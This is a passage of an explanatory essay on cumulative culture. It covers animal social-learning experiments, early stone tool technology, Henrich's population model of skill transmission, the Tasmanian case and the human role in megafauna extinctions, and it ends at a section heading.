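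If Tennie is right, nearly every nut cracker at Bossou found the technique with no more than hints, so it shouldn't be very hard to find. That makes the failures at Seringbara hard for the hypothesis to explain. But critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, since many ignored even the ones that were already open. The evidence from captivity is also mixed. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* found no chimpanzee that invented nut cracking, but it cites one called Mawa that apparently did so in an earlier experiment. The researchers who ran that experiment suspected that Mawa had cracked nuts before, because it learned so fast.

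A better test needs a reward that the animals want and a technique that they can't have come across before. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, built a peanut dispenser for two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in a hole, and push the drawer back. For three months the researchers left the dispenser in each enclosure with about 75 balls around it. None of the chimpanzees worked the drawer, although each group wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off once.

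The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 more chimpanzees learned to use the dispenser, each after seeing it done at least nine times. Most of the watchers never learned, including one called Renate, who saw 406 successes. The more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the faster it tended to learn, but the estimate of how much learning depended on others ranges from 18.5 to 100 percent. Call, who had helped propose the zone of latent solutions, co-wrote the paper.

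This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others something they would be unlikely to discover alone. It does not quite refute Tennie's view, because the learners may have learned only that the ball had something to do with the drawer and worked out the rest themselves. Three months is also a short time in a chimpanzee's life. Still, the difference between no successes in three months and 14 in the next two months is hard to explain if watching others contributes little.

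*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), published the same day, reports a similar result for an animal with a far smaller brain. To open a box, bees had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before they could push a red tab and uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days without a trained bee to watch, and no bee opened one. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so most would have had no longer to solve the task in the wild. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting sugar under the blue tab as well.

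The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators, and five learned to open the box. All five had partners that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. Five other bees had partners that pushed the tabs separately, and none of them learned to open it. A bee that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator made the same movement, so it may have learned to open the box without imitation.

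These experiments make it doubtful that humans stand apart just because they can learn things from others that they could not invent themselves. Bumblebees can do that too, at least with help, and they have no known cumulative culture. In temperate regions their colonies die out every year and new queens start again, so they would have little chance to build on earlier techniques. In both experiments, though, people invented the technique and taught it to some of the animals, which then passed it on. Neither experiment showed animals inventing a technique and then improving it.

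In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for signs of such improvement in the wild. They compared feeding techniques at 35 study sites with genetic evidence of past migration. Some techniques need no tools, some need one, and some need a *tool set*, which is several tools used in order. Chimpanzees in the Congo region, for example, tunnel down to an underground termite nest with a stout stick and then fish in it with a thin stem whose end they have frayed into a brush. The tool sets showed the strongest links between populations that had exchanged migrants. If each population had invented its own tool sets, past migration should have made little difference to which populations had them.

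Gunasekaram and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have a few instances of cumulative culture, and that these stayed few because so few individuals move between groups. More complicated techniques follow migration more closely, but this pattern can't prove that migrants brought the techniques with them, because populations that exchange migrants also come to share genes. Still, a two-tool method looks a lot like a one-tool method with something added, and the zone of latent solutions hypothesis doesn't obviously explain the pattern.

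### Three million years of stone

Early hominins deliberately made and used sharp stone flakes like those that some monkeys produce by accident. In the *Oldowan*, the first widespread stone technology, hominins struck one stone with another to knock off flakes, then cut up carcasses with them. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, found that capuchins in Brazil make similar flakes unintentionally when cracking nuts. Other capuchins produce them by banging stones together but don't use the flakes.

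After making that advance, early hominins did not improve their tools for a very long time. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 stone artefacts from Namorotukunan in Kenya, found in three layers about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. In all three, the makers favored fine-grained stone that breaks predictably, made simple flakes, and rarely turned the stone to strike it from another side. The layers span about 300,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

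The climate was much less stable. Estimated rainfall fell from as much as 855 millimetres a year in the older sediments to under 300 around the time of the first tools, and the wet floodplain gave way to drier, more open country. Hominins seem to have coped using the same flakes. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* reports that hominins at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania also used uniform tools in fern meadows, woodland and dry steppe over 235,000 years. So a simple tool can be very useful in many places without anyone improving it, and its usefulness may have given hominins little reason to try.

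Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, argue against another possible explanation for the lack of progress, that hominins kept losing the skill and starting again. They found no gap in the dates of known African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost it. But dates alone can't show whether each generation copied the last or found the technique afresh.

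The *Acheulean*, which began about 1.76 million years ago, added the handaxe, a large stone flaked on both faces, often into a teardrop shape. Handaxes became thinner and more regular in places, but they remained recognizably the same tool until about 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. Over that period, hominin brains grew from a little over half the size of ours to nearly the same size. This counts against any simple version of the view that better brains bring better technology.

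Handaxes are so alike that some researchers doubt they were entirely cultural. *The Acheulean handaxe* suggests they may have been partly under genetic control, as many birds' songs are. It questions whether hominins could have learned both handaxes and later tools culturally, given that tools changed so much faster after handaxes disappeared. But hominins could also have kept handaxes the same by accurately copying a tool that worked, and people today copy many things without improving them. The slow pace of change is stronger evidence that hominins were not improving their tools than evidence of how they learned to make them.

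### Counting the steps

Finding out when this changed requires some measure of whether one maker could have worked out a tool alone. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used the number of steps, or *procedural units*, in each manufacturing method. Paige compares these units to the steps of a recipe. According to Scientific American, a sharpened flake made in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago took three, while a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19.

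They compared these counts with the most complicated results one could expect without cumulative culture. This baseline came from the tools of living primates, people with no experience of flaking stone, and experiments with random blows (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). The hominin sample consisted of 62 manufacturing sequences from 57 sites (ScienceAlert, *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*).

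| | Steps in a manufacturing sequence |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| From about 600,000 years ago | up to 18 at first, 19 or more later |

For the first million and a half years of toolmaking, hominins made tools no more complicated than a beginner might make. Handaxe makers barely exceeded that level. Tools became much more complicated about 600,000 years ago, and Paige and Perreault infer that by then hominins were building on the inventions of earlier generations.

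The count is a reasonable measure of complexity but a poor one of skill, since a step that takes years to master counts the same as one that anybody could do. It would also miss improvements that make a tool simpler. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that evidence of people building on earlier inventions does not by itself show that the inventions became more complex.

A bigger problem is that usually only stone tools survive. Most chimpanzee tools are sticks and stems, so an archaeologist digging where chimpanzees had fished for termites would find nothing. Hominins who made simple flakes may have used them to make complicated things out of wood, hide or fibre. Little of this survives, but in 2023 Larry Barham and colleagues described two logs at Kalambo Falls in Zambia that someone had notched to fit together at least 476,000 years ago, carpentry that nobody would have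 inferred from the stone tools alone.

The sample is also thin, with an average of about one manufacturing sequence every 50,000 years, so it could easily be missing a few rare but complicated early tools. Both gaps would make cumulative culture look younger than it is, so 600,000 years ago is better read as a latest date for its beginning. Other researchers have arrived at similar dates by looking at what is hard to learn. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when hominins began to fix stone points to wooden shafts. Joining the two is very difficult to learn by watching.

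Even on the later date, more than half a million years passed between the rise in complexity and the first large losses of other species. Tools that improve may be necessary for dominance, but either they improved very slowly at first or something else needed for dominance was still missing.

### Why human culture kept going

Some animal traditions build on themselves a little. Bridges and colleagues describe Imo, a young Japanese macaque that began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade, macaques were dipping the potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. By the 1980s some were digging their own pools in secluded places, where others could not steal the food. Humpback whales' songs also spread between groups and become more complex (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024).

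Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue from such cases that accumulation can't be what made humans ecologically dominant, since other species have it too. They also compare culture with other ways in which animals inherit more than genes. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts her colony with a piece of her mother's fungus garden, and over millions of years the fungus has become quite different from its wild relatives. Such systems can copy very faithfully and accumulate changes, but according to Morgan they all eventually reach limits and stop, whereas human culture can go on changing indefinitely. Morgan and Feldman call this quality *open-endedness*. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already connected the idea to human culture, borrowing it from research that tries to build artificial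 systems that never stop producing new things.

The proposal fits the animal evidence well, since macaques have washed potatoes for decades without developing anything like cooking. But accumulation may still be important even though other animals have some. A species that adds an improvement every century will develop a very different culture from one that adds an improvement every hundred thousand years, even if neither ever reaches a limit. Nobody can observe that a culture will never stop improving. The chimpanzee record covers only 4,300 years, while the tools at Namorotukunan stayed the same for 300,000. Someone who knew only the first two million years of hominin stone tools would have had good reason to think that hominin culture had reached its limit too.

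Morgan and Feldman suggest that how animals think partly limits their cultures. People can plan a long task by dividing it into smaller ones, each with its own goal, and can then add more or rearrange them. Other animals may find this much harder. The bumblebees struggled with even a single step that earned no reward. If so, individual intelligence matters after all, but mainly because it lets people keep adding to what they inherit.

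## How know-how builds up across generations

Arrows can improve over the centuries only if each generation keeps most of what the last one knew and adds something to it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from slipping back. Over many generations, the process produces *cumulative culture*, know-how that no individual could have invented alone. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, nobody has found evidence of it in chimpanzees beyond tools with three parts.

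### Improvement without an inventor

Bitter cassava root contains cyanide. A badly prepared meal doesn't kill right away, but the poison builds up over time. South American peoples developed a long procedure that removes it. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich explained to Dwarkesh Patel how they could have done so without knowing any chemistry.

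Households never prepare a food in exactly the same way, because people forget steps, make mistakes or try something new. Learners then choose whom to copy, and even young children prefer to learn from people who seem healthy and successful. A family that happens to treat its cassava more thoroughly, and has more surviving children as a result, will therefore attract imitators, who may also copy many of its habits that make no difference. Henrich thinks a practice with a large benefit can spread very quickly this way, while one with a tiny benefit might take a thousand years.

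The imitators have to copy faithfully, because a cook who drops a step that seems pointless may not notice any harm for years. When cassava reached Africa without the procedure, people ate it badly processed and developed goitre. Teaching makes copying more faithful, since a parent can correct a mistake the child would never have noticed.

People also combine techniques that already exist. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gives an example from Siberia. When the Khanty adopted snowmobiles, their traditional sledges couldn't take the extra strain. One builder made a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn ones, and other Khanty communities began to copy it. Finally, a community has to retain the techniques it has. If only two people know how to build the new sledge, both could die in a bad winter before teaching anyone else.

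The cultural niche hypothesis depends on this process, and Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) applies it to dominance over other species. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise the book as arguing that people can live in so many habitats and dominate most of the animals there because of the technical and social products of cumulative culture, rather than because each person is so smart.

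Pinker also thinks that people share nearly everything they know, so his hypothesis and Henrich's differ less than their names suggest. They disagree mainly about where improvements come from. Pinker credits people who think hard about a problem. Henrich accepts that reasoning produces some of the variation, but he thinks that luck and error also produce a lot of it, and that improvement comes mostly from how people choose whom to copy. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) points out that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection. This suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation, which makes any one genius less important. Genius still matters, though, since very few of the people who had the ingredients of calculus invented it.

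Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population that shares know-how a *collective brain*. How much it can create and keep depends on how many people it has, how well they are connected, how faithfully they pass things on and how differently they think. The same person will seem more inventive in a large and varied network, because it has more ideas to combine. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 that used the variety of surnames in a county as a rough measure of how varied its people were. People with the same surname produced more patents in more varied counties.

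A population can also be too well connected. If everyone adopts the first decent solution, nobody explores the alternatives long enough to find out whether they are better. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and almost disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T beat it on price and range. In the simulations in *Divide and conquer*, populations developed the most complex culture when they were split into partly separate groups. Very fragmented populations invented many different things but could not keep the complex ones.

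Only one lineage has much cumulative culture, which is odd if it is so useful. Henrich's explanation to Patel is that the early stages bring too little benefit. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and in a group that knows very little, an animal gains more by using it to solve problems than to learn from companions who have nothing to teach. Henrich suggests that hominins got past this point because they lived in large groups on the savanna, which made it more likely that somebody was doing something worth copying. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large those groups were.

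### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that a skill can improve even if nearly everyone copies it badly, as long as enough people try to learn it.

Suppose N people make fishing nets, some better than others. In the next generation, N learners all try to copy the best net maker, and most do worse. Henrich assumes that their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The peak lies α below the skill of the person they copied, so α is the loss in copying. The width of the curve, β, is how much the learners' attempts differ. A few learners in the upper tail, through luck or a good idea, end up better than the person they copied.

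The result follows from two facts about this curve. Its average is slightly higher than its peak, by β times a constant ε of about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up α − βε below the best net maker of the previous generation. And the best of N people can be expected to exceed the group's average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. By copying its best member instead of an average one, the group gains β ln N, and it loses α − βε because the copies are imperfect. So in each generation:

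> change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill grows if this is greater than zero, which requires

> N > exp(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. At a ratio of 5, the threshold is exp(4.423), or about 83 people. At 7 it is exp(6.423), or about 616. The table shows how much the average changes per generation in groups of different sizes, in units of β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change with 20 learners | With 300 | With 800 | With 4,000 |
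|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | +0.6 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +5.9 |
| 5 | 83 | −1.4 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +3.9 |
| 7 | 616 | −3.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −5.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

With 800 learners, a skill of difficulty 7 slowly improves while one of difficulty 9 gets worse. A small isolated group can therefore keep improving its simple tools while losing its complicated ones, even though its members are as clever as anyone else. Someone may well reinvent a lost technique, but the next generation will make worse copies and the technique will fade again. The decline stops when the remaining techniques are easy enough for a group of that size to pass on.

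Because the model uses the logarithm of N, each additional learner adds less than the one before. Going from 300 learners to 600 adds only as much as going from 20 to 40.

### How many people one person can watch

N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be many more than live together. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) tried to measure it by asking Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania about their interactions with randomly chosen adults of their own sex, such as whether they had shared meat or watched the other person make a tool. From 1,201 such pairs and survival data, they estimated that an Ache man watches about 302 other men make tools in his lifetime, and a Hadza man about 395. A male chimpanzee interacts in any way with only about 21 other adult males.

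The difference comes partly from long lives. Two Ache or Hadza who reach adulthood together can expect about 27 years in which both are alive, compared with six for two male chimpanzees. It also comes from visits between bands. The Ache lived in bands of fewer than 30 people on average but moved between them often. Ritual ties, such as an adult's lasting relationship with the person who cut their umbilical cord, predicted contact better than kinship did, so the size of the network is partly a product of culture.

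Hill and colleagues put these numbers into Henrich's model with a difficulty of 5, and found that the foragers would improve the skill while chimpanzees would lose it. That result depends on the choice of 5. By the same formula, 21 individuals can sustain a skill of difficulty up to about 3.6, and 302 can sustain one of up to about 6.3. The difference in numbers decides the outcome only for skills between those limits, and nobody has measured whether nut cracking or bow making falls in that range. The calculation also assumes that chimpanzees copy as accurately as people do. And it counts males, although female chimpanzees use tools more and are the ones that move between communities. One study cited by Henrich and colleagues found that chimpanzee communities with more females have more traditions, but found no such relationship for males.

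### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and excludes children, the old and whichever sex did not practise a given skill, which leaves about 800 learners. In the model, 800 learners are enough for skills of difficulty up to about 7.3.

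Bone tools are the clearest evidence that the Tasmanians lost know-how. Their short list of tools doesn't prove a loss, because mainlanders may have invented some of theirs after the sea rose. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist argues that the earlier ones came from the guts of butchered seals. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts if they were easier to learn.

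Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only thing the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. This is a serious problem for Henrich's model, in which a shrunken population loses its hardest skills first. Henrich suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, in which case they lost a whole craft. Wear marks on older tools give this some support, but there is much less direct evidence for the clothing than for the tools.

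Other archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave things up because they no longer needed them. Grease and ochre on the skin may have kept out the cold better than clothes, and seals may have been better food than fish. Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived on similar food in a similar but harsher climate. The Fuegians had fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn capes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had never lost touch with the continent to the north. The comparison makes it hard to attribute the simplicity of the Tasmanian toolkit to climate, but it involves only two places, which differed in many ways besides population.

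A simpler example is the loss of canoes in the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu. The first inhabitants must have arrived in seaworthy boats. But when the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers worked in the region in the early twentieth century, the islanders had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to reach other island groups, even though they had not run out of wood. Rivers's evidence is too thin to show that a small population caused the loss, but it does show that people can lose a useful skill while they still need it.

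### Whether larger populations have better tools

Islands are good places to test the model because the sea limits contact, so an island's population is fairly close to the number of people who share know-how. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten island societies used to gather food from the sea around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13. The fit is loose, though. The Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia with 1,500.

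In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar relationship among 40 farming and herding societies. Hunter-gatherers don't seem to follow the same pattern. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American groups in which toolkits were richer where food was more likely to run out, presumably because people who might starve have more reason to make specialised tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only two supported population size, and both were about food producers.

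Henrich and colleagues dispute that count because, by their reckoning, three of the six unfavourable studies use much the same data and another contains no test. They also object that the studies use the size of each named group, although hunter-gatherers learn from their neighbours too. This second objection is fair. An Ache man in a band of 30, for example, could learn from ten times as many people. But the objection makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always answer an unfavourable result by saying that the real network was larger. The weak evidence from hunter-gatherers matters for explaining human dominance, because everyone was a hunter-gatherer when the large mammals began to disappear.

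Population growth could in principle explain why dominance came so long after brains reached modern size. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that complex tools and art appeared in each part of the world when its population became dense enough to sustain them. Vaesen and colleagues cite later genetic estimates that don't fit this well. In those estimates, African populations were shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when complex tools and art appeared there, and European populations were at a low point when these appeared in Europe. Estimates of ancient populations from modern genes are rough, so the mismatch doesn't rule the idea out, but it removes most of the match in dates that was the main evidence for it.

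### Whom people copy

The model also assumes that everyone copies the best person available. But people in small societies often say they learned from a parent. Vaesen and colleagues report that population size has no effect on skill in simulations where everyone copies their parents or the majority. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) adds that the model works as claimed only if some people are implausibly skilled.

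Henrich had already considered the case where learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents the rest of the time. In his equation, skill then changes *p* times as fast, but the number of learners needed for skill to grow stays the same. The number is unchanged only if children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as they would copying anyone else, the group suffers the whole loss but gets only part of the gain from copying the best person. If half of all learning were from parents, a skill of difficulty 5 would then need about 6,900 learners instead of 83.

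Henrich and colleagues have a better answer: people usually learn the basics at home, then update them by learning from someone more skilled. The Aka of Central Africa say that they learned most things from their parents, but boys and young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. In another study in the Congo Basin, adults had learned food taboos from their parents but no longer held the same ones. But updating can raise skill only where learners can tell who is better, which is easier with hunting than with, say, herbal medicine.

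In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people make virtual tools in a computer game. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net that earned more. They could then look at another member's work, with scores to guide their choice. Small groups were much more likely to lose the net for good and fall back on the arrowhead. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the conclusion depends on the level of analysis. A larger group can easily have a better top player without having a better average player. *Complexity and technological evolution* also points out that the experiment tested whether groups could keep a complicated tool, which is easier than inventing one.

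In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result with paper planes. They had 543 students either fold planes alone or fold one after studying planes from the previous "generation". Over eight generations, planes flew 1.2 metres further when each student saw one earlier plane, but did not improve when students saw two or four. Students who worked alone improved by 1.4 metres over eight attempts. Students who saw several planes had to study all of them, good and bad, and the more they saw, the less accurately they copied.

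The two experiments are compatible because Derex's players could copy a high scorer and ignore everyone else, as the learners in Henrich's model do, while Fay's students could not. So a larger group helps if its members can find the best person and concentrate on copying them. Outside the laboratory, people who live together for years have a good chance of finding out who the best hunters are.

Weaving in Tonga is one of the few cases where researchers have measured how much skill is lost in copying. Adrian Bell studied women learning a difficult technique and found that their results followed the lopsided curve Henrich had assumed. According to Henrich and colleagues, Bell's estimates of α and β make it quite plausible that weavers would lose the skill if their instructors were not good enough. Weavers had already lost it once, after European contact, and people began to reconstruct it from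 a tattered museum specimen.

### What teaching and speech add

The loss in copying depends on the species as well as the skill, although the model treats it as fixed for a given skill. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues compared children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys using a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. The first stage was to slide a door, the second was to press a button to slide it further, and the third was to turn a dial to slide it further still. The children got stickers, and the chimpanzees and capuchins got food.

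After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The three- and four-year-old children had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children solved the whole box. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's movements and gave away some of their stickers, and those who received more of this help got further. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching among the chimpanzees or the capuchins. Both species mostly used the box to get food for themselves.

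The children had some advantages that have little to do with passing on know-how. They had grown up with buttons and dials, and it is probably easier for a child to give away a sticker than for a chimpanzee to give away a grape. The link between help and success is also only a correlation, since children who were good at the box may have attracted more attention. Still, the chimpanzees had twelve times as long. Some of them worked out the first stages, so the box was not simply too hard for them, but others seldom built on their discoveries.

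Thomas Morgan led an experiment, published in 2015, that tested the effects of teaching and speech separately. The researchers taught 184 people to strike sharp flakes from a stone, as the makers of Oldowan tools did, and each learner then passed the skill to the next in a chain. Some learners saw only finished flakes, and others could watch someone make them. A third group had a teacher who could slow down or adjust the learner's grip, a fourth had one who could also gesture, and a fifth had one who could speak. The researchers measured more than 6,000 flakes.

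People who watched a knapper did little better than people who saw only the flakes. Teaching helped, and teaching with speech helped most. This is probably because a good flake depends on the angle of the stone's edge and the exact point of the blow, and someone who only watches can't tell that these matter more than, for example, how the knapper sits. A teacher can point at the edge, and one who can speak can also say what is wrong with it. The explorers who ground nardoo without roasting it also couldn't tell which steps mattered.

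Morgan and his co-authors suggest that early hominins could not teach well, which would help explain why Oldowan tools stayed the same for some 700,000 years, and that the handaxe may have required teaching or a simple form of language. These suggestions go some way beyond the evidence, because the learners in the experiment had minutes to pick up a skill that a young hominin could have practised for years, and people used to spoken instruction may be unusually bad at learning without it. The experiment does show that speech makes it easier to teach someone to make even a very simple tool, and there is no obvious reason it would help less with a complicated one.

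Speech also lets people learn from events they did not see. Hunters in the Kalahari share what they know about animals in stories around the fire, so a listener can learn from a hunt elsewhere. In Henrich's model, this raises N, the number of people someone can learn from, while teaching lowers α, the loss in copying. Because the model uses the logarithm of N, lowering α by 2.3β has the same effect as multiplying N by ten. If early humans became much better at explaining things to one another, that could have mattered more than any growth in their numbers.

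## Cooperation and weapons in the hunting of large animals

Hunter-gatherers pass on much knowledge about animals, including how to kill those many times their own weight. Killing was probably the first way people reduced the numbers of other species across whole continents. Some hunters have good weapons but little help, while others have plenty of help but hardly any weapons, so comparing them gives some idea of what technology and cooperation can each achieve alone.

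### Where and when the large animals died out

Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more are still alive (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*). The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few small mammals or plants died out over the same period. Most of Australia's losses came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's giant flightless birds survived until about 600 years ago. In places that no earlier hominin had reached, all the well-dated extinctions happened around the time people arrived or later. Earlier ice ages had climate swings at least as severe, without comparable losses of large animals.

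Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared humans and climate as explanations for the extinctions across 229 regions. They counted 177 large mammal species that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago and calculated the share of such species each region lost. No region of sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved, lost more than 13 percent. Nearly every region of Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, lost more than 30 percent, and Uruguay lost 78 percent. Eurasia, where other hominins had lived first, fell in between. This history of human settlement accounted for 64 percent of the variation between regions, while the best model based on climate accounted for 20 percent.

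One likely reason is that African animals lived alongside hominins while hunting slowly improved, so they had time to evolve some defence. Animals elsewhere first met hunters who were already skilled. This fits Pinker's idea that people can outpace animals' evolved defences. But Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable species earlier. The 229 regions are not 229 independent tests, because many are on the same continent. Sandom and colleagues corrected for the similarity of neighbouring regions, but the comparison still covers only a few continents.

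Each animal inherits two copies of its genome, and in surviving species the differences between them give a rough idea of how many animals were breeding at different times in the past. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used this method on 139 species and found that 91 percent had declined. Overall, they estimate that numbers fell by about 3 percent between one million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89 percent since. A model that related each species' earlier numbers to temperature and rainfall failed to predict the later collapse. Of the 32 models they compared, the best used only the date when people arrived. A population that splits into isolated herds can look like one that shrinks under this method, but it seems unlikely that so many species split at around the time people arrived.

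The case for climate is strongest in the north. Sandom and colleagues found a link between climate and extinction only in Eurasia. For North America, *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) used counts of radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate the numbers of people and large animals between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Animal numbers fell when the temperature fell, and showed no relationship with human numbers. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) had used the same data and linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Stewart and colleagues object that the earlier method did not separate uncertainty about dates from changes in population.

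The result is good evidence against the idea that a rapidly growing human population killed off large animals as it spread across the continent. It is weaker evidence against hunting in general, since a small and fairly steady number of hunters could gradually deplete a species without any correlation between the two populations.

Researchers disagree about whether humans or climate caused the late Quaternary extinctions of large animals. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviews 360 papers. Of these, 82 attribute the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both, while most of the rest name no main cause. Global studies overwhelmingly point to humans, as do nearly all studies of islands, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic tend to point to climate. It seems most likely that people were the main cause worldwide and that climate made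 the losses worse in some northern regions. This would reconcile the regional findings, and climate alone does not easily explain why the losses were so concentrated among large animals and came at such different times.

### Why a little hunting was enough

Few people were alive when most of these animals disappeared, but they could have wiped out a herd by killing slightly more animals each year than it could replace. Suppose that a herd of 1,000 large animals can grow by 4 percent a year, and that hunters kill 6 percent a year. They kill 60 animals in the first year, little more than one a week. The herd then shrinks by 2 percent a year, halves in about 35 years and falls to about 130 animals after a century. If the hunters instead kept killing 60 animals every year, the herd would be gone in 28 years.

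The same hunting would do little harm to an animal that breeds quickly. A population that can grow by 30 percent a year would still grow by 24 percent. Large mammals breed slowly; an elephant is pregnant for about 22 months and usually goes several years between calves. Slow breeding would explain why body size predicts extinction so well, even if hunters had no preference for large animals. In 2001 John Alroy simulated hunting in North America, assuming that people hunted at random and with modest effort, and that their population grew slowly. The simulation correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 of 41 large species.

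People could also keep hunting a species after it became rare. Wolves that depend on one kind of prey starve when it becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. People who ate roots, fish and rabbits could keep up their numbers without mammoths and still kill any mammoth they met.

Svenning and colleagues reject the fast version of the hunting explanation, as did critics who objected that a small human population could not have swept through a continent so quickly. In South America, sites where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years. The extinctions could have taken that long if hunters killed only slightly more animals than the herds could replace. A population that shrinks by 0.1 percent a year takes about 690 years to halve and 6,900 to fall to a thousandth of its size. Someone who hunted it for 40 years probably wouldn't notice the decline of about 4 percent.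 People therefore didn't need to intend the extinctions, or even know that they were causing them.

### Spears, distance and fire

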